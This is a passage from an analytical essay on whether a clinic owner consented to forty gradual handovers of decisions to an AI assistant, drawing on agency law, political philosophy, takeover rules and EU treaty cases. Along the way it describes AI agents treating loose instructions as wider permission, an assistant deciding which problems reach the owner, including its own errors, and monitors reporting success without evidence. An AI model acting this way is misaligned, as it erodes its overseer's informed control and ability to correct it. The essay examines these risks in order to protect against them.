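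The reply also applies only to handovers that went through such a procedure. The owners of the ten clinics made private decisions, and their patients had no representatives to vote for or remove. A legislature could still regulate the result and may be better placed to do so than voters in a referendum. Lacy and Niou point out that legislators can more easily vote in sequence and trade votes, so they have a better chance of avoiding a package that hardly anyone wants.

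Elected governments also keep some of their legitimacy because voters can replace them. Americans who disliked the combination they got in 1980 could elect a different House two years later. Handing over parking permits doesn't affect that power, but other handovers could weaken it. For example, if the town council lets AI decide which proposals come to a vote, the AI takes over the mayor's job of setting the agenda, and residents can't vote the AI out.

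## General, tacit and after-the-fact consent to the total

The company can also defend the total even if the forty consents don't add up to consent to it. The owner might have consented to the total in a single act, by giving general permission at the start or approving the result afterwards, or she might have consented just by carrying on.

### "Do whatever helps the clinic"

People sometimes consent once to a long series of acts that nobody has described yet. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, ask donors for broad consent because nobody knows which studies will use a sample in ten years. Manson's *The Scope of Consent* holds that consent can be open but bounded. On this view, a donor permits research she has never heard of, but she doesn't permit the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police or insurers. Manson separates the question of what consent covers from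 informed consent, a stricter doctrine that requires researchers to give people a lot of specific information first.

Suppose the clinic's owner had said on the first day that the assistant could take over any office job it did as well as a person. This consent would be broad but limited, and it might cover all forty handovers. She would have no more reason than the donor to complain that she hadn't foreseen the details.

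"Do whatever helps the clinic" is a harder case than the donor's consent. The donor permits a type of act, and outsiders can usually tell whether something is research. The owner's instruction names only a goal, and almost anything might serve it, including moving the clinic to another town or keeping bad news from an owner who takes it badly. If the assistant also judges what helps, nobody else can enforce the limits of the instruction.

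Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a way to read such instructions. (The law doesn't recognise software as an agent, so the agent would have to be the company, which a court might consider merely a supplier. The rules are still a useful comparison.) Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. An agent may do what the principal's words designate or imply, along with anything necessary or incidental to her objectives, as a reasonable agent would understand them. So a mechanic asked to fix the brakes may order parts but may not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. By this test, "do whatever helps the clinic" covers paying small bills, but a reasonable agent would hesitate to read it as permission to decide what the owner hears about.

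Judges have read even sweeping words narrowly. Alma Duncan signed a document that gave her daughter a list of powers. According to Bench & Bar, a Kentucky lawyers' magazine, it also let the daughter do "any and every further act" on her behalf. When Duncan later entered a Kentucky nursing home, her daughter signed an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The state's supreme court held that the daughter had no authority to sign it, according to Justia's summary of *Ping v. Beverly Enters., Inc*.

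Machines may read loose instructions less cautiously. In October 2026 OpenAI described AI agents that had treated routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone intended. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, imagines a resident who tells a household robot to "keep the house tidy". The robot passes the kitchen to a second robot, which works with a third to throw out expired items. Each reading may be reasonable, but most people wouldn't expect tidying to include throwing away their property.

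Haklidir proposes measuring such scope creep as the fraction of an agent's present permissions that lies outside the original consent. If the owner's first-day permission covered 24 of the forty jobs, the score would be

1 − 24/40 = 0.4.

But if she had said "do whatever helps the clinic" and the assistant thought that all forty jobs helped, the score would be

1 − 40/40 = 0.

An instruction without a boundary makes this measure useless, since nothing the assistant does can count as exceeding it.

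A general permission may also expire. Manson imagines a man who asks for a kiss, hears yes, and runs out of the room. If he comes back for it twenty years later, he can hardly rely on the old answer. Similarly, under Section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. So the company couldn't rely forever on something the owner had said when she still had a receptionist and could easily change her mind.

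The company's own conduct also makes it hard to argue that the clinic's owner gave general permission. It asked her forty times. If she had already let the assistant take on anything useful, the company had no need to ask about bills or job applicants. Each request also suggested to her that the assistant could do only what she had approved so far.

### Powers that need express words

American law doesn't let people grant some powers in general terms. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is a model law about documents that authorise one person (the agent) to act for another (the principal). Under section 201, an agent may give away the principal's property, create or revoke a trust, or delegate the agent's own authority only if the document expressly says so. A clause that lets the agent do everything the principal could do isn't enough. The drafters chose these powers because of the risk they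 pose to the principal's property and inheritance plans. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2026) makes this rule law in Utah.

By analogy, the assistant should need express permission to choose which matters reach the owner, since that power weakens her check on all its other powers. She gave that permission at handover 35, when she approved a description of exactly that task. The rule would stop the company from relying on "do whatever helps the clinic", but it wouldn't undo what she approved.

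The Act doesn't list running a business among the powers that need express words. Under another section, if someone grants general authority over a business she owns alone, the agent may decide where it operates, how it keeps its accounts and how it hires and pays its staff. So the owner could have let an agent run most of her clinic with one short phrase. But that phrase would have shown her the total, which none of the forty descriptions did.

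An agent who stands to gain from a decision needs more than general consent to make it. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that a principal's consent to ordinary dealings can cover later transactions she would rather have avoided. But consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal must concern a specific act, or a type of act that she could reasonably expect, and the agent must first disclose the material facts. Suppose the owner lets the assistant decide which further jobs would help the clinic, and the company earns a fee for every new job the assistant takes on. Her general instruction might cover the jobs, but it wouldn't cover the company's conflict of interest unless she knew about the fees.

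### Carrying on without objecting

John Locke used tacit consent to explain how a government could have authority over people who never expressly agreed to it. The *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. This covers landowners, but also someone who takes lodgings for a week or merely travels on the highway. The company could similarly argue that an owner who used its assistant every working day for two years tacitly consented to the total handover.

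In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and whose staying aboard therefore doesn't show that he consents to the captain's rule. Hume also thought that tacit consent is possible only if the person believes the matter depends on his choice.

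Unlike the man in Hume's example, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, the clinic's owner chose to sign the contract, and at first she could easily end it. Suppose that ending it in the second month would have cost her $500 for temporary help, while ending it after two years would have closed the clinic for six weeks. Staying in the second month showed that she wanted the assistant, but it did only a few jobs then, so there was hardly a total to consent to. By the time it did many, leaving would have been so disruptive that staying no longer showed much about what she wanted. Hume also argued that staying implies consent only if a person believes the matter depends on her choice. This is a problem for the company too, because the owner thought her choices concerned bills and job applicants, and nobody had told her that she was also deciding how her clinic would be run.

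Silence can sometimes be consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a board that its next meeting will be on a different day, asks for objections and waits. If nobody speaks, all the members have agreed. Simmons thinks their silence counts as consent because they know that the chairman is asking for it, how they can object and how long they have to do so. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences for the objector.

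The owner's silence about the total does not meet most of these conditions. Nobody asked her about it or gave her a set time to object, and by the end objecting could have closed her clinic. A letter could have met several of the conditions if it had listed the forty jobs, given her a month to take back any she wanted and offered help with the change. But the assistant would have had to class the letter as something she should see.

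Simmons also objects that Locke confuses consent with acts that may create an obligation for other reasons. A traveller who uses the roads may owe something towards their upkeep without having agreed to the government. Likewise, the owner owes the company its fees for two years of good work, but she can pay them in full without having agreed to let the assistant run her clinic.

Tacit consent is an even weaker basis for the gradual disempowerment of a whole society. Locke thought tacit consent binds a person only while she remains in a country, and that only express consent makes her a permanent member of its society. So even on Locke's generous view, people who carried on using AI systems wouldn't have agreed to a loss of influence they could never reverse. They also couldn't escape that loss by leaving if every country had made the same handovers.

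### Approving the total afterwards

An owner might also look back over two years and decide she is happy with the result. Whether this can count as consent is disputed. Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, imagines that Bethany has let him cross her lawn but withdraws the offer because she wrongly believes he took her garden gnome. He can prove who the real thief is, so he knows she will later say it would have been fine to cross. It is still wrong for him to cross today. Similarly, the company couldn't justify taking control of the clinic by predicting that the owner would come to like it.

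Her later approval is also less reassuring if the handovers produced it. Dougherty discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan about "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves listeners calm and rational but gives them new preferences. Odysseus has asked his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. When he hears the song, he calmly asks them to let him go. Dougherty thinks they must, but when he polled a conference audience, 27 people thought the sailors could keep Odysseus tied and 10 disagreed. Anyone who sides with the 27 should also be wary of approval from an owner whom the assistant has gradually taught to be content with less control. On Dougherty's view, her new wishes would be as much hers as the old ones.

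Under agency law, a principal's silence can widen an agent's authority. DeMott, in *Ratification*, quotes an official comment on section 2.02, under which it matters whether the principal knew of similar past acts and acquiesced in them. If the assistant had paid a $550 bill and the owner had noticed and said nothing, the assistant might reasonably have taken the silence as permission to pay other bills of that size.

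Acquiescence of this kind can drift. If she tolerated ten increases of 10% in a row, a limit of $500 would become

$500 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $1,297.

But she can see from a bill for $1,297 how far the limit has moved, and object to it, whereas she couldn't tell from the description of handover 40 how much the assistant already controlled. Acquiescence also covers only similar acts that the principal knows about, so letting a few large bills pass wouldn't give the assistant permission to hire staff.

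Ratification lets a principal approve an unauthorised act afterwards, with the same effect as if the agent had had authority all along. The company can't easily combine this with its main argument, that the forty approvals had already authorised the total, because then there would be no unauthorised act to ratify.

A principal has to know what she is approving in order to ratify it. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification made without knowledge of the material facts doesn't bind her if she didn't know she lacked that knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* quotes a California court that required the same knowledge whether the approval was express or implied.

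People can't escape responsibility for what they approve by ignoring obvious warnings. Judge Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, gives the example of a principal who approves the purchase of a chandelier without inspecting it, knowing that it came from an old building. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal has accepted that risk. The case concerned a marketing company whose contractor had sent unlawful text messages advertising loans. The company knew that the contractor might use text messages, but had no evidence that any were unlawful. The court held that the company hadn't ratified the messages, because text-message marketing was too common to make a reasonable person investigate.

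The owner could say that each of her forty handovers was commonplace too. The company could answer that forty together, in an office where she now had little to do, should have made her investigate. That answer is good if she noticed how little she was deciding and chose not to ask why, but much weaker if the assistant's choice of what to show her kept the clinic looking normal.

The company could also point out that she enjoyed the benefits. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), an agent exceeded his authority by buying property, which his principal then received. The principal learned that the purchase was unauthorised only after he had sold the property and could no longer return it. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that keeping the benefit under those circumstances didn't amount to ratification. In a later Arkansas case, Justice Smith concluded that a principal does ratify an unauthorised contract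 if he knows that an agent has made it in his name and, without knowing the details, lets it go ahead while enjoying its benefits. An owner who learned about the total only when she could no longer run the office herself is more like the first principal. If she had suspected in the first year that the assistant was taking over and had welcomed the free time, she would be more like the second.

Even someone who accepts a benefit with full knowledge may not be accepting everything connected with it. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement, but the court held that this wasn't clear without further investigation, partly because nothing the client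 signed stated that it would. Similarly, the owner's monthly payments to the company show that she wanted the month's work, but no invoice stated that paying it would also approve the total.

If the owner keeps the assistant for another month only to avoid closing the clinic, she is not necessarily forgiving the company. DeMott explains that in American law, a principal who ratifies an act to avoid a loss can usually still bring a claim against the agent. Silence doesn't always count as consent either. In Germany, someone who has made a contract with an unauthorised agent can ask the principal to confirm it, and if the principal doesn't reply within two weeks, the law treats this as a refusal.

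Harris argues in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* that ratification is really about whether courts should treat the agent's agreement as the principal's own, not whether the principal personally agreed. Courts may treat it that way if a principal who knows the facts waits too long to object. A court could therefore hold the owner to the total without finding that she had ever agreed to it.

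### Selling oneself a little at a time

In the cases so far, the owner could have consented to the total, but it was hard to find an act by which she did. Some totals may be too large for anyone to consent to. Nozick tells two stories in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* about how much of a person's life other people can come to control.

In Nozick's first story, people in a minimal state raise money by selling rights over themselves. These might include the right to decide which drugs the seller may use, how much of her income goes to causes she may dislike, and whom she must fight. Nearly everyone sells, but keeps one share in each right to be able to vote at the shareholders' meetings. Since every person has their own shareholders, there are soon far too many meetings. So people trade shares until each of them owns one share in everybody, including themselves, and a single meeting can decide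 everything. Nozick called this *demoktesis*, ownership of the people by the people. It looks very much like a modern democracy with wide powers.

Nozick meant the story to show how a more powerful state could in principle grow out of a minimal one through voluntary sales, and to make readers see such a state as one in which people partly own each other. He didn't believe any real state had arisen this way. His theory of property holds that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." This principle resembles the company's claim that forty valid consents make a valid total.

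But even Nozick didn't accept every series of fair purchases. Nozick argued that if nobody may seize all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all either, even though each purchase might be fine by itself. So a defender of Nozick could accept each clinic's contract with the company and still object if the company ended up controlling every clinic that patients could reach. The sellers in the story also knew they were selling rights over themselves and kept a vote on how others used those rights, whereas the clinic's owner thought she was getting help with office work.

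The second story, the Tale of the Slave, starts with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master becomes kinder and punishes the slave only for breaking stated rules. Later he demands only three days' work a week from his slaves, then lets them take jobs in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. He hands his power to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on how to use it. They let the remaining slave argue with them before they vote, then promise to let him break a tie, and finally count his vote with theirs. Nozick asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

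The question is meant to suggest that none of the changes ended the slavery, and that a citizen whom the majority can tax and command is still in something like the slave's position. This goes too far if it relies on our failure to find the change that did, since the two ends of a series can differ even without a sharp line between them. It is still a good warning against treating one vote among 10,001 as control over one's own life. The slave never consents to anything and the people who sell shares in themselves consent to every sale, but both end up ruled by a large assembly. So we can't tell from the assembly's powers whether anyone agreed to them.

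### Mill and Nozick on contracts of slavery

Nozick thought that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. On this view, if the owner had knowingly agreed to hand over every decision in her life permanently, the size of the transfer would be no reason to invalidate it.

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. We respect people's voluntary choices for the sake of their liberty, and someone who sells himself gives up all use of it after that one act. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Nozick could reply that people give up future choices all the time, as when they give away a house or have an irreversible operation. Mill agreed that ordinary life constantly requires us to accept particular limits on our freedom. But someone who gives away her house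 keeps the freedom to decide where to live next, which a slave loses along with all other choices.

Mill's objection therefore depends on the person being unable to change her mind, but ordinary consent can be withdrawn. Dougherty argues that, outside binding contracts, a person's present refusal overrides her earlier consent, provided she is in a suitable state of mind. He thinks the best explanation is that we are better off with a rule that lets us change our minds and makes others less likely to mistake what we want. If that is right, even a very broad permission for an AI system needn't resemble selling oneself, because the person who gave it can take it back.

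Most handovers to AI are very far from slavery. The clinic's owner can end the contract, sell the business or take a job elsewhere, and she is free to spend her evenings as she likes. Many owners let a human manager run their business for years, and nobody doubts that they can consent to this. If she had seen the whole list and wanted the assistant to run her clinic, both Mill and Nozick could have accepted her decision.

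A permanent handover of a whole society's decisions would be much closer to Mill's case, because it would take away people's power to choose again. Mill's reasoning would count against it even if everyone alive had read the full list and signed. Nozick's reasoning would let people sign away their own rights, but not those of anyone who refused.

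## When a fresh, explicit consent is owed

If the clinic's owner didn't consent to the total, whether beforehand, tacitly or afterwards, the company could still have asked her for fresh consent, but no single handover seemed like the time to ask. Lawmakers have faced the same problem where a buyer can gain control of a company a few shares at a time, or a country can give up its powers treaty by treaty. Several legal systems therefore have rules for when a series of small steps requires a new decision about the whole.

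### A fixed number

The law firm Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code* explains that in Britain, any person or group who acquires 30% or more of a company's votes must offer cash for all the remaining shares. So must a holder who already has between 30% and 50% and buys any more. The 30% threshold applies to purchases made "whether by a series of transactions over a period of time or not", as quoted in *UK: the Takeover Code (Concert Parties) Regulations 2008*, and the holdings of people acting in concert are counted together.

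The Takeover Panel (2023), which runs the code, requires the buyer to offer at least the highest price it paid in the previous twelve months. The other shareholders get a chance to leave on good terms, which may be what the clinic's owner needed most, but they don't vote on whether the buyer may have control. Under the code, purchases from many willing sellers don't count as general acceptance of a new controller.

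Buyers often respond by stopping just below 30%. In 2018 the retailer Sports Direct raised its stake in the department store chain Debenhams to 29.7%, which gave it influence without requiring it to bid. A buyer who crosses 30% by mistake can usually sell enough shares to get back below it instead of making an offer.

Suppose, as before, that each handover moves 2% of the clinic's decisions to the assistant. The assistant reaches 30% at the 15th handover, ordering supplies, so the company would have to ask about the total then. But the timing depends on what we count. If we count spending instead of decisions, the assistant might not reach 30% until it takes over the budget (40).

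A share can also grow when nobody hands anything over. The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) describes a company with 40 ordinary shares, which carry one vote each, and 6 founder's shares, which carry ten. An investor with 15 ordinary shares has 15 of the 100 votes. If the founder retires and the founder's shares become ordinary ones, the investor has 15 of 46 votes, or 33%. The panel counts this as an acquisition, but it normally excuses an "innocent bystander" who had no reason to expect it.

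Something similar could happen at the clinic if the assistant makes 28 of every 100 regular decisions and the owner closes a department where people made ten of the others. The assistant would then make 28 of 90, or 31%. There is less reason to excuse the company than the investor, because a letter to the owner costs almost nothing, while a compulsory bid can be very expensive.

### Counting a series as one decision

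Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, uses a description instead of a number. Section 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, requires a board to get the approval of a majority of the company's shares before selling "all or substantially all" of its assets. The board must give shareholders at least 20 days' notice stating that they will consider the sale.

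In late 1973 a shareholder sued to stop the Signal Companies from selling their oil business for $480 million without a vote. Quillen (1974), in *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc*, held that shareholders must approve a sale if the assets are quantitatively vital to the company and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. This sale didn't qualify. Signal had begun as an oil company in 1922, but since 1952 it had bought makers of trucks and aerospace equipment, and by 1973 oil brought in only about 15% of its revenue. (Quillen did halt the sale over doubts about the price, on condition, as the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc* (1974) records, that the shareholder put up $25 million as security.)

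In 1950, selling the oil business would have meant selling nearly everything Signal had, but after twenty years of acquisitions, the same sale was a minor one. A test that compares each step with the company's current state can therefore miss a change that happened slowly.

The Hollinger case shows this more sharply. Strine (2004), in *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc*, took "substantially all" to mean "essentially everything" and let a newspaper company sell London's *Daily Telegraph* and its sister papers without a vote. They had brought in 49% of its revenue in 2003. But in 2000 the company had already sold most of its Canadian newspapers, also without a vote. In that year the Canadian and Telegraph groups together accounted for

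50.8% + 26.8% = 77.6%

of revenue. The company kept a profitable group of papers in Chicago, so its shareholders still owned a real business. Even so, two sales had removed most of what they owned in 2000, and nobody had asked them about either. Strine even treated the company's long record of buying and selling newspapers as a reason why no rational investor would have thought the *Telegraph* safe from sale. Earlier steps had made the later one look normal.

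The description is also hard to apply. Weinstein, Banks and colleagues (2023), in *What Constitutes a Sale of "All or Substantially All" of a Company's Assets*, report that lawyers find the cases unpredictable. The security company Mandiant sold a division that had earned 57% of its revenue the year before, and a judge ruled in 2023 that the sale needed no shareholder vote because Mandiant was a cybersecurity company before and after. In 1981 another judge had required a vote when a maker of steel drums, planning to switch to plastic ones, sold a business that brought in 45% of its revenue. Weinstein and colleagues point out that this company could equally be called a drum company before and after its sale.

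In a dispute over Liberty Media's bonds, the courts had to decide whether to add separate steps together. The bond agreement barred Liberty from transferring substantially all of its assets. Liberty disposed of businesses on three occasions from 2004 and proposed a fourth disposal in 2010. The bondholders wanted the court to count all four together. According to Katz, Lam and McLeod (2011), in *What Constitutes a Sale of Substantially All Assets?*, Delaware's supreme court refused, because each was a separate decision made for its own reasons and not part of a plan to strip the company. The court said that bondholders who wanted wider protection should have negotiated for it.

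The lower court had also considered a doctrine that treats separate steps as one if they were part of a binding commitment made in advance, depend on one another, or were planned as parts of a single transaction. The supreme court declined to adopt it. That decision matters for the clinic because email (8) and bill-paying (22) depend on each other, since each removed a check on the same invoices.

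If each handover is 2%, the owner would get a vote under the Delaware cases between the 26th and the 38th, because judges have found that sales of 51% to 75% of a company's assets were sales of substantially all of them. But on the reasoning in the Liberty case, the handovers would count together only if the AI company had planned them as a series, perhaps in a sales document that led customers from the diary to the budget. If it just offered whatever came next, each handover would count separately as 2% and the owner would never get her vote, though she would lose the same control either way. A judge might add that the business was a clinic before the handovers and still is.

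This rule therefore handles drift worst, because people who drift have no plan. The owner could have protected herself as the court advised the bondholders to, with a clause in the original contract under which all handovers count together, whatever anyone intended.

### A material change

Medical researchers have to go back to volunteers when the facts change. Under the Common Rule, which governs most research funded by the US government, consent forms must include, where appropriate, a promise to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on clinical trials completed in 2025, adds that researchers should assess whether such findings call for renewed consent. If they do, the revised form should clearly identify what is new.

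Whether fresh consent is owed depends on whether the new information could change a reasonable participant's mind, however many small events produced it. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, gave thousands of women either hormones or a placebo. In 2000 and again in 2001, the researchers told participants that women on hormones were having more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, and that the trial was continuing because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. They stopped the hormone trial in 2002. No participant could have noticed this pattern from her own health. An independent board was adding up the cases and decided when the women needed to know.

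Nobody at the clinic had that job. If somebody had, the owner would have heard from them when her receptionist left, because from then on refusing a handover meant doing the work herself. She would have heard again at handover 22, when one system began both reading the email and paying the bills. An advantage of this trigger is that it can apply between handovers, while other rules wait for the company's next request. Its weakness is that someone has to judge what is material, and a company that earns money from the arrangement will tend to count little as material.

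European data law has a rule that looks similar but works differently. An organisation that relies on consent to use someone's data for one purpose generally needs new consent, or some other legal ground, to use it for another. The European Data Protection Board's guide *Consent under GDPR* (2026) advises organisations to seek separate consent for each purpose. In 2019 France's data regulator fined Google €50 million, partly because users had to agree to every purpose at once.

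The clinic's company would easily pass this test because it asked for separate consent to each of the forty tasks. Separate consents keep people from having to accept several purposes to get the one they want, but they don't help someone who accepts each purpose without ever seeing them all together. The company therefore also needed to ask the owner about the forty tasks as a whole.

### A change in who governs

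Countries that join the European Union also face the clinic's problem, since each new treaty may transfer only a little more power. In 1972 Irish voters changed their constitution so that Ireland could join what was then the European Communities. When the government later planned to ratify another treaty, the Single European Act, without a referendum, the economist Raymond Crotty sued. Ireland's supreme court held in 1987 that the voters' original permission also covered later changes, as long as these didn't alter the essential scope or objectives of the Communities. Most of the new treaty passed that test, but the judges ruled by three votes to two that its section on foreign policy would limit the state's freedom to decide for itself, which only the people could approve.

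The voters approved it that May, with about 70% in favour. Irish governments have put the major European treaties to referendums ever since. Voters rejected two of them, the Nice treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon treaty in 2008, and approved each in a second vote the following year, after other governments had given assurances on matters such as Irish neutrality. The public had a real opportunity to refuse, though the government could ask again after a refusal.

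In 2009, Germany's constitutional court accepted the Lisbon treaty but struck down part of the German law that went with it. Some of the treaty's clauses let European leaders change how the Union took decisions without a new treaty, unless a national parliament objected within six months. The court held that a chance to object wasn't enough, and that Germany's representative could agree to such a change only after the German parliament had passed a law approving it. It also held that the Union must not acquire the power to extend its own powers, and that Germany could join a European federal state only if the German people decided to. Parliament passed a replacement law within three months.

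Britain's European Union Act 2011 was stricter on paper. It required a referendum on almost any treaty change that moved power from Britain to the Union, and a minister had to state whether each change did so. No referendum took place under the act, because ministers concluded that none of the changes agreed while it was in force needed one. The 2016 vote on leaving the Union was held under a separate law, and Parliament repealed the act in 2018 as Britain prepared to leave. The act may have discouraged governments from agreeing to transfers, but it never led to a decision about the total power transferred.

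In all three countries, the need for fresh consent depended on the kind of power being transferred, and the government had to ask for it. The Irish test is the easiest to apply to the clinic. The owner originally wanted help with office work, and the diary, supplies and small bills all fit that purpose. Drawing up the budget, at handover 40, does not, because a budget settles what the clinic will try to do. The German court likewise named public spending among the decisions that a self-governing people must keep. Under the Irish test, the company owed the owner a fresh request at handover 40, but by then she had no receptionist and the assistant selected most of what she heard. A rule that requires fresh consent only for important powers will come too late if the less important ones go first and make the others hard to refuse.

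### Two triggers for handovers to AI

The company should also ask about the total before the owner can no longer undo it. Suppose that reversing all forty handovers would close the clinic for 30 working days, with each handover adding an equal 0.75 days. If the clinic could survive being closed for ten working days, the owner could still reverse thirteen handovers (9.75 days) but not fourteen (10.5 days), so the company would have to ask before the fourteenth.

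Real handovers don't add equal amounts, and the number of days would jump when the receptionist left. The last reversible point is also hard to recognise until it has passed. As a practical drill, the owner could run the office without the assistant for a day or two every few months and see what nobody can do any more.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) shows why the drill has to be real. It describes a woman with no training in software engineering who used AI agents to build the software that runs a healthcare practice. Several monitors showed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks were not counted. An owner who asks the assistant whether the clinic could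 manage without it may likewise get a reassuring answer with no evidence behind it.

The woman let agents write and review the code, but she still had to approve everything before it went into use and every lesson before it entered the agents' permanent instructions. Like the reversibility trigger, this puts the human decision at the point where a change becomes lasting. This single case shows that a small practice can work this way, though the study doesn't establish that her method prevented failures.

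The other trigger is the first handover that lets the AI influence later requests for consent. At the clinic this seems to be handover 35, when the assistant began choosing which matters reached the owner. From then on, it could affect what she knew when the company asked her to consent to something more.

The assistant's influence could begin much earlier, though. If the company sends its requests by email, the assistant has handled them since handover 8. It might summarise a two-page description in one line or file it under routine business. If the company avoids this by sending requests about the assistant's powers some other way, such as by post, the trigger returns to handover 35.

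| Trigger | What counts | Who must ask | Where it applies at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Share of all decisions (30%) | The buyer, in a takeover | 15 |
| Series as one decision | Combined size, and effect on what the business is | The company's board | 26 to 38 if the handovers count together, otherwise never |
| Material change | News that could change her mind | The researchers, in a trial | When the receptionist leaves, and at 22 |
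| Change in who governs | Powers outside the original purpose | The government | 40 |
| Last reversible point | Time needed to take the work back | The AI company | 14 |
| Influence over requests | What the AI can do to her information | The AI company | 35, or 8 if requests come by email |

The triggers fall at widely different handovers, but they don't deserve equal weight. Consent must be informed and free. At handover 14 the owner was about to lose much of her freedom to refuse, and at handover 35 she was about to lose an independent view of her own clinic. Asking for her consent at each of these points would have protected the conditions that make any later consent worth having. The 30% rule is a useful backstop because it requires no judgment about what is reversible and would have applied at handover 15. Counting the series as one sale, or waiting for a change in who governs, would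 have delayed the request until it was nearly pointless.

### What a valid request contains

The forty descriptions were accurate, so a valid request has to offer more than accuracy. At handover 35 the company might have written something like this:

"With this change, the assistant will make about 70% of the regular decisions at your clinic. It already reads your email and pays your smaller bills, so no person now checks those invoices. It would also decide which problems you hear about, including problems with its own work. If you say no, everything else stays as it is. If you want some jobs back, we will pay for temporary staff during the switch."

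The letter opens with the total because the owner can't agree to something nobody has described to her. A list of all thirty-five tasks would be complete, but she would have to work out the total herself. British takeover rules similarly require that shareholders have enough information to reach "a properly informed decision", according to Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026). The owner's information should include how the powers interact, at least where their combination weakens her ability to notice and correct mistakes.

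She also needs to be able to say no without ruining her business. The EDPB treats consent as invalid if people suffer for refusing, and requires organisations to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. The clinic can't quite meet that standard, because handing over the bills may take one click, while replacing a receptionist takes much more. A company that pays for temporary staff comes much closer. A refusal also has to take effect everywhere. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that agents given work by another agent may continue it after the user has withdrawn permission.

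The owner shouldn't have to rely on the assistant, or on the company that profits from it, for the facts. When a new share issue would take someone past 30%, the Takeover Panel normally waives the compulsory bid only if independent shareholders approve. The clinic's owner has no fellow shareholders, but her accountant could check the 70% figure and run the drill. Asking a second AI system may help less than it seems to. In the case Ferris and Bonilla studied, the agents reviewing the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots. For hard decisions, the woman separately asked models from several companies the same question. That is a better method, but she still had to judge the answers herself.

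Finally, the owner should have time to think, and Delaware's 20 days would be reasonable. Silence shouldn't count as a yes, and for a decision this large, neither should a tap on a pop-up. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests that for the most sensitive decisions, users should have to prove who they are, as they do when they log in to a bank. That would at least make it hard to agree by accident.

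### Too many requests

People who see too many requests stop reading them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports a March 2026 workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of cookie banners, which have taught people to click without thinking. The experts expect the same to happen if AI agents ask about every decision.

This is a good objection to asking more often, but the company could have sent the clinic's owner fewer, better requests. If she is willing to spend two hours on them over two years, forty requests get three minutes each. If the company instead grouped the routine tasks into four batches and she spent ten minutes on each, she would have 80 minutes left for two questions about the total handed over to AI.

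The experts mention that an agent could also ask less often by learning what its user wants and asking only when it departs from the expected path. That might work well for individual bookings or payments, but it would fail for drift, because after thirty handovers, anyone would expect a thirty-first. The current total has to be compared with where the owner started, or with the last total she explicitly accepted.

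The clinic's owner could also consent to some of this in advance. When a company is about to sell shares to the public, the Takeover Panel can excuse a named investor from having to make a future bid if the company discloses the highest percentage of votes the investor could reach and the investor then buys no more. In the same way, the company supplying the clinic's assistant could have said on the first day that the assistant might come to make up to half of the clinic's decisions. If the owner accepted that ceiling and knew roughly what reaching it would be like, the company wouldn't need to ask again until it wanted to go higher. But few customers can imagine that on the first day, so her consent to a low ceiling that she could raise later would mean more than her consent to a high one.

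### Arbitrary lines

The 30% threshold is arbitrary but still useful. Nothing important changes between a 29% stake and a 31% stake. Britain's threshold was 40% when the compulsory bid began in 1972, and the panel lowered it to 30% two years later. But with a fixed threshold, buyers know exactly when they must make an offer, whereas lawyers have to guess how Delaware's more principled test will apply.

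A worse problem is that people will arrange their affairs to stay under a numerical limit. The company could stop at 29%, or, if the limit were on the number of handovers, call three jobs one handover. Britain responds by counting together everyone acting in concert, and Delaware had to close a similar gap. In the Hollinger case, the company argued that it needed no vote because a subsidiary was formally selling the newspapers. Strine pointed out that on this argument a company could sell every business it had without asking anyone. Section 271 now counts the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries as the parent's own. The equivalent for AI would be to count the powers of every agent the assistant directs as the assistant's own, so that it couldn't stay under the limit by passing work to them.

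Drills and independent checks also make gaming harder, because it is difficult to hide that nobody at the clinic can do the payroll.

### Asking after dependence has set in

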